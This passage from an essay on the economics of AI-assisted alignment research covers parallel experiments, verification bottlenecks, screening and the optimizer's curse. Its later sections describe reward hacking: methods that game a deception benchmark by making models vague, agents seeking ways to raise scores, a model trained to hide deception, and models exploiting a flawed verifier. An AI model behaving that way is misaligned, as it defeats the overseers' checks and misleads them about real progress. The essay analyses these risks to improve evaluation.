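A team can also use its chips to run each experiment faster. With ten chips, it could test the ten ideas at once, giving each idea one chip for half an hour. If training sped up in proportion to the number of chips, it could instead test them in turn, giving each idea all ten chips for three minutes. This would take at most the same half hour, and the team could stop early or improve the next idea. In practice, adding chips rarely speeds up training proportionally, and the agent needs time between runs to study the result and write new code. The shorter the runs, the larger the share of the total time these pauses take up.

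### When a deadline is close

The harm from a delay can change even when the research does not. Suppose developers plan to train a much more capable model in ten weeks and need a method for reducing deception before they start. If each test takes a week, losing the first week may do little harm. Losing a week when only two remain could mean that they train the new model without the method, even though the price and length of the tests have not changed.

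In the example with 100 candidates at $100 a test, suppose the cost of delay rises from $100 to $1,000 a round. The best plan then has four batches, of 40, 30, 20 and 10 candidates, instead of 13. The engineer expects to run 65 tests instead of 55, but to finish in two rounds instead of five.

A hard limit on the number of rounds raises costs sharply only when it allows just one round. At the original prices, the best plan costs about $6,000 with no limit, $6,900 with a limit of three rounds, $7,650 with two and $10,100 with one. As in Scherer's calculations, a team gets much of the benefit of stopping early from a single chance to look at the results and decide whether to go on.

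A deadline can also change which approach to try first. In Weitzman's example, omega was the better project to start with only because the department could turn to alpha afterwards. If the department has time for just one project, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 on its own, compared with 19.7 for omega. Weitzman expected that a binding time limit would generally shift the search towards safer options.

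Without a near deadline, waiting can save money. If the price of AI kept falling thirteenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the year to September 2026, the same model calls would cost 19% less after a month. A team should subtract this saving from what it would lose by waiting. For a problem that nobody expects to meet for years, the saving might be larger than the loss.

### When the team doesn't know what matters

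The models so far assume that the team knows what a good result looks like and which factors affect it. Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, asked what happens when the team is unaware of some important factors. They compared selectionism, in which a team runs several independent trials and then picks the best one, with trial-and-error learning, in which it changes its actions, and if necessary its goals, as new information appears.

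Sommer and Loch simulated both strategies as searches on a rugged landscape, where each point is a combination of choices and its height is the payoff. The landscape is rugged because the choices interact, so changing one can alter the effect of many others. A search that makes only small improvements can get stuck on a low peak. When the team knows all the important factors, more interactions justify running more parallel trials, since each may end on a different peak.

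Unknown factors can reverse this result. The team then ranks its trials on incomplete information, and the highest-ranked trial may do badly once the missing factors take effect. De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*, explain that a missing factor doesn't spoil the team's choices about the others if the factors hardly interact, but those choices may be wrong too if the factors interact strongly. Parallel trials then give less information, and the best number of them may fall as the problem gets more complex.

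Loch, Solt and Bailey (2006), in *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture*, summarise the advice for four situations:

| | Few interactions | Many interactions |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the important factors | Plan one approach and prepare for known risks | Run parallel trials and pick the best |
| Important factors are unknown | Learn by trial and error | Run parallel trials, but pick only after a full test |

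In the last case, the better strategy depends on how long the team can wait before choosing. If it can keep every trial going until a realistic test reveals the missing factors, parallel trials are better, because a single line of work may get stuck at a poor local optimum. If it must choose before then, Sommer and Loch found that trial and error is better. For a new product, a realistic test would mean offering fully working versions to real customers.

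De Meyer and colleagues describe a project that shows why an early test may not be enough. In the late 1990s, two companies built the first plant to use Circored, a new process for turning iron ore into iron briquettes with hot hydrogen. The process had worked in a laboratory prototype, and the companies had drawn up detailed lists of risks. The first phase of the start-up went well in February 1999, but a series of problems followed, most of which were not on the lists. For example, material stuck to the pipe walls, and dust circulated where it should not have. Each repair meant spending days cooling the plant, removing the explosive hydrogen and reheating the plant. Successful production began in March 2001. Comparing ten laboratory prototypes would probably not have helped the companies much, because these problems appeared only at full scale.

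Sommer, Loch and Dong tested the predictions on 58 startups in Shanghai. Trial and error had the highest potential when unknown factors were important. Parallel trials did best when the business was also complex, but only if the founders could wait to choose until they could assess true market performance. These results support the theory, but the evidence is thin because the 58 firms were spread across four situations. The founders presumably also chose their own strategies, so abler founders may have chosen differently from the rest.

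For the team working on deception, the unknown factor might be that training can make a model vague. If vague answers score as honest on the benchmark, the team could test ten methods at once and pick the one that produced the vaguest model. A broader test with ordinary questions would expose the problem, and the team could safely wait for its results before choosing. Cheap execution helps because it lets the team take all ten methods as far as the broader test. It helps much less if the unknown factor appears only in a far larger model or after months of use. Trial and error has a related weakness, since a team can adjust only to problems it notices during the work.

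De Meyer and colleagues suggest that when important factors are unknown, a team may have to learn more before it runs trials in parallel. For example, a team could try two or three quite different methods for reducing deception, read the models' answers closely, improve the benchmark and then test many more methods. This order is slower at the start, but the larger batch would be tested on a better benchmark.

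If parallel trials are cheap and learning is expensive, they recommend running many trials and selecting among the results. If learning is cheap and trials are expensive, they recommend adjusting a single effort over time. If both are cheap, they recommend combining the two strategies in an evolving "ecology" of small experiments. The five agents in the study by Chen and colleagues worked in roughly this way, running in parallel and sharing their findings.

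Lenfle (2011) objects in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that most of this literature treats the decision as one between fixed alternatives. On Lenfle's account of the Manhattan Project, scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium by 1941, and the project eventually used three. Its managers combined approaches and added new ones along the way rather than picking just one. Alignment researchers can also combine methods if one makes a model more honest under pressure and another keeps it from becoming vague. A decision model that assumes exactly one of N candidates is right leaves out such combinations, so it may undervalue running approaches side by side.

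## How many approaches are worth running if checking stays expensive?

The calculations so far used a single price for each approach, which assumes that building and checking get cheaper together. But AI agents mostly reduce the price of execution. In Nelson's fighter example, the $10 million price of a prototype covered both building and testing. Suppose that building and testing each cost $5 million, and that only building then gets cheaper.

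The Air Force should still add prototypes as long as each one saves more than it costs to build and test. If each month of delay costs $1 million, a fourth prototype saves an average of $6.9 million and a fifth saves $4.1 million.

| Building one prototype ($m) | Testing it ($m) | Best number | Expected total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 137.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 122.4 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 120.4 |
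| 0 | 0.5 | 9 | 95.3 |

Even if building were free, the best number of prototypes would rise only from three to four, because a fifth would save less than the $5 million it costs to test. Once building costs less than $1.9 million, further cuts don't justify more prototypes. A tenfold cut in the price of testing raises the best number from four to nine.

The same limit applies to alignment research. By the earlier figures, execution costs $22 and a two-hour check costs $300, so free execution would make an approach only 7% cheaper. The best number of approaches grows with the logarithm of the price cut, so a 7% cut would justify about one-seventh of an extra approach if each had a 40% chance of success, or one or two extra approaches if each had a 5% chance.

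*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author pays once to produce a result, but every reader who wants to rely on it pays again to verify it. If three safety teams each spent two hours checking the same result, checking would cost $900 and execution would be about 2% of the total cost.

### When the number of checks is fixed

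A team may be unable to buy more checks at any price, because few people are qualified to do them. Suppose its one specialist can check ten results a month, while its agents produce 30. After six months, 120 results are waiting, and if the specialist checks them in order, a new result will wait a year. The specialist could check the newest results first, but would then never reach two-thirds of them. Either way, the team gets ten checked results a month, the same as if its agents had produced only ten a month.

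Queues form even when the specialist can keep up on average, because results arrive unevenly and some take longer to check. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying checking times, the average time from arrival to verdict is 1/(c − a) months, where c is the number of results the specialist can check in a month and a is the number that arrive.

| Results arriving each month | Average number waiting or under review | Average months to a verdict |
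|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 |

Going from 8 results a month to 9.5 is a 19% increase, but each result then takes four times as long. If delay is a problem, the team should accept that its specialist will sometimes have nothing to check.

A single specialist also makes the search sequential, however many agents are running. Suppose agents test all ten ideas for reducing deception in half an hour, and each idea has a 40% chance of working. If the specialist checks them one at a time and stops at the first success, they will need an average of two and a half checks, or five working days. Running each idea only when the specialist is ready for it would add little more than an hour, and would let the team use each verdict to improve the next idea. Weitzman's rule for ordering a search then applies to the checks, and the order in which the agents run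 the ideas hardly matters.

### Signs that the bottleneck is moving

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% of them and shrunk for 25%. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. For someone who saved the average of nearly seven hours a week, that is at least an hour and a half of checking.

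Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. It also didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many of them seemed worth considering. A laboratory that can test only 20 ideas should do better with 200 to choose from than with 40, as long as it can tell which ones are promising.

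Scientific journals have a similar problem. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, reports that submissions rose in 2025 by about 20% at Elsevier, to more than 4.2 million, and by more than 30% at Springer Nature. For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by 4% to 6% a year. At one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If invitations had exactly doubled, reviewers would have accepted about as many as before.

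AI didn't start this decline. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of review invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

### Why checking may stay scarce

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the shortage in economic terms. An agent's work on a task is useful only if the agent costs less than a human and someone can afford to verify the result. More computing power reduces the agent's cost. The cost of verification is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is good, divided by the expert's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for a compiler to find a programming error to years for an investor to learn whether a start-up was a good bet.

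Experienced people check faster but charge more, so hiring them may not make verification cheaper. Catalini and colleagues also worry about where future experts will come from, since agents are taking over the junior work that used to give people experience.

Part of their conclusion follows from how the model defines verification. A check counts as execution once an automatic test can do it, so verification is whatever only humans can still do. How fast that remainder shrinks is an open question, and the answer differs between fields. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. Even in mathematics, people have to understand the proofs, and one of the company's researchers expects "proof indigestion".

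In Achim's model of peer review, cheaper research can reduce the total amount of verified knowledge. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the journal editor sees only how ambitious it is. When ambitious studies are expensive, weaker researchers have little reason to imitate stronger ones, so ambition is a useful sign of quality. Cheaper execution gives them more reason to do so, which makes ambition a less reliable sign. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak work, find reviewing less worthwhile and do less of it. If the editor could see quality directly, cheaper research would never reduce verified knowledge.

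A laboratory that pays its own reviewers may be able to keep them, but it can no longer treat the effort behind a result as a sign of quality. A human researcher who spent three weeks on extra experiments probably believed in the idea. An agent can run the same experiments in an afternoon for an idea that nobody believes in, so the laboratory needs another way to decide which results an expert should review.

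### Cheap tests before expensive ones

One option is to screen results with a cheap test and send the expert only those that pass. Suppose agents produce 100 methods, of which ten work, and that the screen costs $3 a method and a full check costs $300.

| Screen | Working methods that pass | Failing methods that pass | Full checks | Working methods found | Cost per working method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
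| None | all | all | 100 | 10 | $3,000 |
| Good | 80% | 20% | 26 | 8 | $1,013 |
| Poor | 50% | 40% | 41 | 5 | $2,520 |
| Useless | 30% | 30% | 30 | 3 | $3,100 |

The good screen rejects two of the ten working methods but cuts the number of full checks needed to find each working one by two-thirds. If the specialist can do only ten full checks a month, they will find an average of three working methods with the good screen, 1.2 with the poor one and one with no screen.

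Losing a fifth of the working methods matters little if the agents can easily produce more. But if only one method in the batch works, the good screen has a one-in-five chance of rejecting it and leaving the team with no working method. A team should therefore screen more strictly when it has plenty of good candidates than when it is looking for a single rare one.

Removing repeats is a screen that takes especially little effort. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models AI systems that propose candidates, verify them and retrain on those that pass. Some discoveries are much easier to find than others, so these systems keep finding the easy ones again. The number of candidates needed for D different discoveries grows in proportion to D^α, where α is greater than 1. If α were 1.5, making ten times as many discoveries would take about 32 times as many candidates. Without a filter for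 repeats, the number of checks would grow just as fast.

Chen and colleagues screened their agents' work in stages. Before training began, an AI monitor read the code for each method and rejected any method that broke the rules. A separate program scored the trained models. Each problem had roughly 150 scored methods. From the top scorers, the researchers chose the one that did best on the benchmark hidden from the agents. They tested only that method in longer simulated conversations and on a larger model. The agents also had to write a short paper on each method before seeing its results, so that a person could understand the method without rerunning it.

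A team with a limited testing budget can run a few accurate tests or many rough ones. Thomke and Bell found that a few accurate tests are better when each test refines the one before. If the tests find different problems, many rough ones may be better. In work on reducing deception, one quick test might catch vague answers, another a loss of general ability, and a third a method that works under only one kind of pressure. Together they could find more problems than a single, more precise measurement of honesty.

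### Stopping weak approaches early

A team can also stop an experiment before it finishes. Successive halving, which machine-learning researchers use to tune training settings, starts many runs at once and repeatedly drops the worse half. A team with 16 methods would start all 16, then continue with the best eight, four, two and finally one.

| Stage | Methods still running | Hours of training reached | Chip-hours added |
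|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

This takes 40 chip-hours, compared with 128 for running all 16 to the end. With 128 chip-hours, the team could instead start 48 methods and finish the best six. If the team has enough chips, the best methods still finish in about eight hours, because it doesn't have to wait for other methods to fail before running them. This saves much of the compute that a sequential strategy would save, with almost none of the delay.

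Successive halving may well drop a good method that starts slowly. For example, one method might remove 30% of the deception after an hour and 35% after eight, while a better one removes 10% after an hour and 60% after eight. The team can reduce this risk by finishing a few rejected runs to see how often the early ranking was wrong. Chen and colleagues call for research on when to stop experiments and on which quick measurements predict the results of long ones.

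The same idea can save an expert's time. A specialist who needs 16 hours for a full check can do five in ten working days. In 78 hours, the specialist could instead spend 15 minutes reading each of 40 results, two hours on each of the best ten and 16 hours on each of the best three. If one result in ten is good, full checks of five random results will find half a good result on average. The staged plan does better if each of its three finalists has more than a 17% chance of being good, and the quick readings don't have to be very accurate to achieve that.

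### Forecasting the result

The least demanding way to screen approaches would be to predict each experiment's result without running it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave general-purpose language models pairs of research ideas and asked which had worked better. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing.

By October 2026, AI models had become much better at predicting experimental results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and run 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Five models then predicted how much each change had raised or lowered the score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its forecasts accounted for about half the variation in results (R² = 0.49).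 The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69%, with an R² of 0.13.

If the gains follow a bell curve, the idea a forecaster ranks first achieves, on average, a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured relative to the average idea. Bansal and colleagues put this fraction at about 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, so choosing by Kimi K3's forecasts would lose almost two-thirds of the possible gain.

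Under the same assumption, we can estimate how many experiments a forecast can replace. Suppose a team has 100 ideas. Running only the idea that Opus 5.5 rates highest would give the same average gain as running 16 ideas chosen at random and keeping the best. Running only Kimi K3's highest-rated idea would match the best of just three or four random runs.

These figures may be too favourable for a real search. Half of the changes Bansal and colleagues asked for were meant to make the score worse, and ideas that are all meant to help are probably harder to rank. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks: the R² for GPT-6 Astra was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

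Records of earlier experiments make forecasts more accurate. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to choose three experiments out of 16, and measured how far the gain from the best of the three fell short of the gain from the best of all 16. In one set, the experiments changed how a model learned to write code, and each took about 400 chip-hours. Random choices fell short by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Using Claude's forecasts cut the shortfall to 2.2 points, and giving Claude 34 earlier results cut it to 0.8.

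Across five sets of experiments, such records reduced the loss by an average of 58%. Records from other research settings also helped in most cases. For one small model, Wang and colleagues measured how well the predicted ranking matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Raising the forecaster's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the match only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

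Failed approaches are therefore worth recording, even if they don't suggest what to try next. A large first batch can make up for some of the resources it uses by improving the choice of later experiments, a benefit that Nelson's model leaves out.

Model forecasts are still far from replacing experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), which also had models predict experimental scores, found that their accuracy was halfway between that of a simple guess and the best possible. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by about October 2030.

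All these forecasts predict a score that a program can calculate. They save chips and agent time, but a specialist may still need to check whether a high score means the method works. If a benchmark counts vague answers as honest, a forecaster that has learned from its scores will give high ranks to methods that make models vague, and the specialist will use the month's ten checks on them.

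## What happens to the best of many results when the check is unreliable?

A team that tests many methods usually keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores contain errors, that method is probably better than average, but its score is probably too high. This overestimate is likely to grow as the team tests more methods.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the method with the highest score tends to be worse than its score suggests. This happens even when the scores are unbiased, meaning that repeated tests of any one method would average out to its true value. Bidders for contracts face a similar problem, the winner's curse. The contractor who bids lowest has often underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job.

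### How far the top score overstates the truth

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high. With ten such options, it is on average 1.54 too high.

Suppose a benchmark for deception has a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If a team tests ten methods that have no effect, the best will appear to reduce deception by 4.6 points on average. With 150 such methods, about the number Chen and colleagues scored on each problem, the best will appear to reduce it by almost eight points.

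Ben-Haim proves the general result by comparing the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's, but its true value is no higher, so its score must overstate its value by at least as much as the best option's score does. Because the scores are unbiased, the best option's overstatement averages zero, so the winner's average overstatement can't be below zero.

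The problem shrinks when the options differ a lot. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation of the error apart, the top score is too high by 0.54 on average, and the team picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers are from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

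If every method had the same test, the top scorer is still the best choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the mistake is to believe the estimate of how good that choice is. This could lead the team to a bad decision later, such as releasing a model because the winning method seemed to remove most of its deception.

A fresh test of the winner gives an unbiased estimate, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose among the top scorers, so the winner's score on that benchmark is probably a little too high as well. Their later tests of the winner alone avoid this problem.

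### What the winner is really worth

The gain from testing many methods depends on test fidelity, here meaning the correlation, r, between a method's score and its true value. At r = 0 the scores are useless, and at r = 1 they rank every method correctly. If both scores and true values follow normal distributions, a check with r = 0.9 ranks two random methods correctly about six times out of seven, and a check with r = 0.5 does so two times out of three.

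A method that scores k standard deviations above the average has, on average, a true value r × k standard deviations above the average. The winner's expected true value is therefore:

r × M(N)

Here M(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows very slowly with N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on choosing among AI answers, gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N). The table shows the winner's expected true value, in standard deviations above the average method.

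| Methods tested | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.31 | **1.68** |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.76 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | **1.62** | 2.27 | 2.92 |

Testing 20 methods with a good check (r = 0.9) gives a better result than testing 1,000 with a poor one (r = 0.5). A team using the poor check would have to test about 1,500 methods to match the result from those 20. If execution were free, the good check would therefore be the better choice even if each use took up to 75 times the resources. For a team already testing 100 methods with r = 0.5, raising r to 0.65 would help as much as testing ten times as many methods.

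The poor check also makes its winner look much better. With r = 0.5, the random errors vary more than the true values do, and the best of a thousand methods scores about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, where the standard deviation is that of the true values. With r = 0.9, the best of twenty scores only about 2.1 above the average on the same scale. The first winner appears three times as good as the second but is slightly worse.

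Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this by combining each score with what the team expected beforehand. Here that means multiplying the score by r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between methods. A score of 6.5 then becomes 1.6, which matches the true value. The correction can change the ranking of methods only if they had different checks. For example, a method that scored 3 on the poor check has an expected value of 0.75, which is lower than the 0.81 expected for a method that scored 1 on the good check.

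Ben-Haim objects that the team may not know the probabilities needed for this correction. A team with many scores can estimate part of what it needs by testing some methods twice and seeing how much the scores change, but this measures only the random part of the error.

### Testing fewer methods more often

If the errors are random, a team can also improve a poor check by repeating it. Suppose the team can run only 1,000 checks, with r = 0.5, but can execute as many methods as it likes. It could check 1,000 methods once each, or check fewer methods several times and average each method's scores.

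| Methods | Checks of each | r of the average score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.92 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.79 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.88 | **2.20** |
| 50 | 20 | 0.93 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.97 | 1.81 |

The team should test about a hundred methods ten times each. Even testing twenty methods fifty times each would give a better winner than testing a thousand once. The team could do better still by testing every method once or twice and then retesting only the promising ones, much as successive halving does with training runs.

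Averaging removes only errors that change from one test to the next, such as those from the random order of training data or a small sample of questions. If a benchmark counts vague answers as honest, it will do so in all ten tests, and the average will contain the same error.

### Methods that fool the check

The formula assumes that errors are random and unrelated to how a method works. But some methods may raise the score without solving the problem. If 1% of methods do this, a batch of ten has a 10% chance of including at least one, and a batch of a hundred has a 63% chance.

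Suppose such a method always gets the top score but is really no better than average. The team then gets the usual benefit of choosing the best only if the batch contains no such method, which has a probability of 0.99^N. With r = 0.9 for the other methods, the results are:

| Methods tested | Chance that at least one fools the check | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.25 |
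| 23 | 21% | **1.38** |
| 50 | 39% | 1.22 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.00 |

The team should test 23 methods, even if further tests are free, because each method beyond that makes the expected result worse. Random error can't cause this decline. In the earlier table, the thousandth method added very little but did no harm. The best number of methods doesn't depend on r, because a more precise score doesn't help against a method that always ranks first.

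A second check of a different kind, such as the ordinary questions that expose vague models, can help. If it catches nine in ten methods that fool the first check, only about one in a thousand gets through both, and the best number rises to about 130.

Real cases may be milder than this, because a method that fools the benchmark won't always get the top score. They may also be worse, because such a method may be worse than average if it trains a model to hide its deception. The share of methods that fool the benchmark may also grow during a search, since agents that can see the score may look for ways to raise it.

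Simple random noise doesn't explain everything researchers have observed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward models, which are AI models trained to score answers. If a reward model's score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would always raise the expected true value. In the experiments, the true value rose at first and then fell. The paper concludes that either the noise had a different distribution or there was some other kind of error.

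How well selecting by score works depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when true values and errors are both normally distributed, pushing the score higher still improves the true value, even if the two are related, as long as the errors vary less than the true values. But very large errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. In that case, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a team may need a correlation of 0.99995 between score and true value to select the top 1% safely. Hardly any benchmark could achieve that, and a team that measured a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary methods wouldn't know which kind of errors it had.

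### Choosing among many AI answers

These effects are easy to study in language models because a model can write thousands of answers to one problem. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a scorer chooses one. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), most studies of this method assume an accurate scorer, which is rare in practice.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) examines what happens when the check is inaccurate. The study used 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers each. The problems were in mathematics and programming, so the correct answers were known. Several reward models scored the answers. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of answers (N) grew, the chance that at least one was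 correct rose quickly, but the chance of choosing a correct one often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell.

With only a few answers, the difference in averages matters most, and the scorer usually does better than chance. With many answers, the choice depends on the extremes. If the scores of wrong answers vary more, the best-scoring wrong answer eventually overtakes the best-scoring correct one. For normally distributed scores, this happens at roughly:

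N* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about seven answers if the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, but at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. A team would therefore need to know the spread of the scores quite precisely to tell whether a hundred answers were too many.

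Yano and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop generating answers without knowing which ones are correct. Their program fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the higher-scoring curve as the correct answers, and estimates N* from the result. It never stops before 32 answers. On problems where extra answers did harm, this improved accuracy and saved computation. But it assumes that correct answers score higher on average, so it may not work if the scorer's mistakes are bad enough to make that false.

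Other checks only pass or fail an answer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that a team can make up for good answers being wrongly rejected by producing more answers. But if the check wrongly accepts bad answers, producing more doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are bad.

The good screen from the previous section passed 80% of working methods and 20% of failing ones. If one method in ten works, 31% of the methods that pass are working ones, however many are screened. Halving the number of working methods rejected would raise that share only to 33%, while halving the number of failing methods accepted would raise it to 47%.

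False rejections are common but often harmless when a team is choosing among many answers, because it can still find one that passes. For example, the standard evaluation software for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, looks for "The answer is" followed by a number, and marks correct answers wrong if they use another phrase. False acceptances are harder to deal with. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a system can keep generating programs until one passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behaviour. But these tests also pass some incorrect programs.

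A success after many failures is especially suspect. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model solves a problem half the time, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if it solves the problem only 1% of the time, 83% are wrong. A long run of failures suggests that the problem is hard, so the answer that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves this and finds the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where AI judges also underestimated how often the check was wrong. The same applies to an alignment team whose 150th method is the first to pass.

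An overall accuracy figure can hide an error of this kind. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested checks on written explanations of decisions, using a task where a program knew exactly how good each explanation was. One check ignored padding, so it scored explanations that cited everything above precise ones. It chose the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. If its errors were random, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.8 with true quality, which looks good. But when researchers trained a model against this check, the model reached a nearly perfect score while the true quality of its explanations fell behind. An otherwise exact check with random errors in 5% of the information it extracted chose wrongly only about 4% of the time.

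Imperfect checks don't always do serious damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code using an AI judge's verdicts instead of unit tests. In one run, a 30-billion-parameter model finished with a score of 0.869 on real unit tests, compared with 0.884 for training with error-free checks. In another, a 4-billion-parameter model peaked early and then got worse while the judge's scores kept rising. Training draws on many verdicts, so some random errors may cancel out, whereas a team that picks a single winner depends on the most extreme score.

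### Do unreliable tests favour parallel work?

Loch and colleagues answered yes to this question in their 1999 draft and no in the abstract of the 2001 article. The published proof is hard to find. The University of Pennsylvania's repository has a file under the 2001 citation, but it contains the 1999 draft with the new abstract on its cover page. The answer likely changed because the draft's appendix contradicts its main text.

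In this version of the model, any result may be wrong, so the engineer keeps testing until sufficiently confident that one design is the best. In the main text, Loch and colleagues argue that worse tests mean more rounds to reach that confidence. More rounds mean more delay, so running more tests in each round becomes worthwhile.

The proof in the appendix instead compares the cost of one more test in a round with the uncertainty it removes. A less reliable test removes less uncertainty at the same cost, so the best number of tests in a round falls. This is the opposite of the theorem it is supposed to prove, but it agrees with the 2001 abstract, which refers to "test efficiency" instead of learning between tests. Loch and colleagues may have noticed the contradiction and corrected the theorem to match the proof. The appendix's argument is also incomplete, because it leaves out how reliability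 affects the cost of later rounds, on which the main text bases its argument.

Either argument can be right, depending on the conditions. Suppose a team starts out 50% sure that a method works and must become 95% sure whether it does. If a test is right 95% of the time, one is enough. If it is right only 75% of the time, the team could run tests one by one until one verdict leads by three, which takes an average of 5.6 tests and as many rounds. Or it could run nine at once and follow the majority, which would be right 95% of the time. If each test costs $100 and each round of delay costs another $100, running nine at once costs $1,000, compared with about $1,110 for testing one by one. The lower reliability therefore makes it worthwhile to run nine tests at once instead of one. The 1999 model doesn't allow several simultaneous tests of the same design, but the same reasoning about delay applies.

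Now suppose the team doesn't need a particular level of confidence and just wants the best return on its money. Each approach costs $322 to run and check, and one standard deviation of true value is worth $10,000. The team should test 13 approaches at once if r = 0.9, but eight if r = 0.5, because a ninth would then add only $307 of expected value, less than its cost.

Unreliable tests favour parallel work when a team needs a fixed level of confidence and delay would be harmful. This might apply to a safety requirement that developers must meet before a release. Many of the extra parallel tests are repeats that make a verdict more reliable, so they don't justify trying more approaches. When a team can stop as soon as further tests aren't worth running, unreliable tests favour trying fewer approaches.

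### Cheap screening in drug discovery

Execution has been getting cheaper in drug discovery for decades. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, and drug candidates are more likely to fail in clinical trials than they were in the 1970s.

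Scannell and Bosley wanted to know how much better or worse tests would have to be to outweigh changes in the number of compounds screened. In their model, each compound has a score on an early test and a true value, such as how well it would do in later trials. Both are normally distributed, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. A compound goes forward if its score is above a threshold, and counts as a success if its true value is above a second threshold. Screening more compounds lets a company set a higher threshold for the score and still select the same number.

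The next table assumes that 1% of compounds are good enough to succeed, and uses the model to give the share of selected compounds that are good.

| Correlation with the true value | Selecting 1 in 1,000 | Selecting 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved decisions more than screening ten times as many compounds. They think most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 as small, or would be unable to detect it. At a correlation of 0.2, screening ten times as many compounds barely helps, and raising the correlation to 0.3 helps more. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as screening ten times as many.
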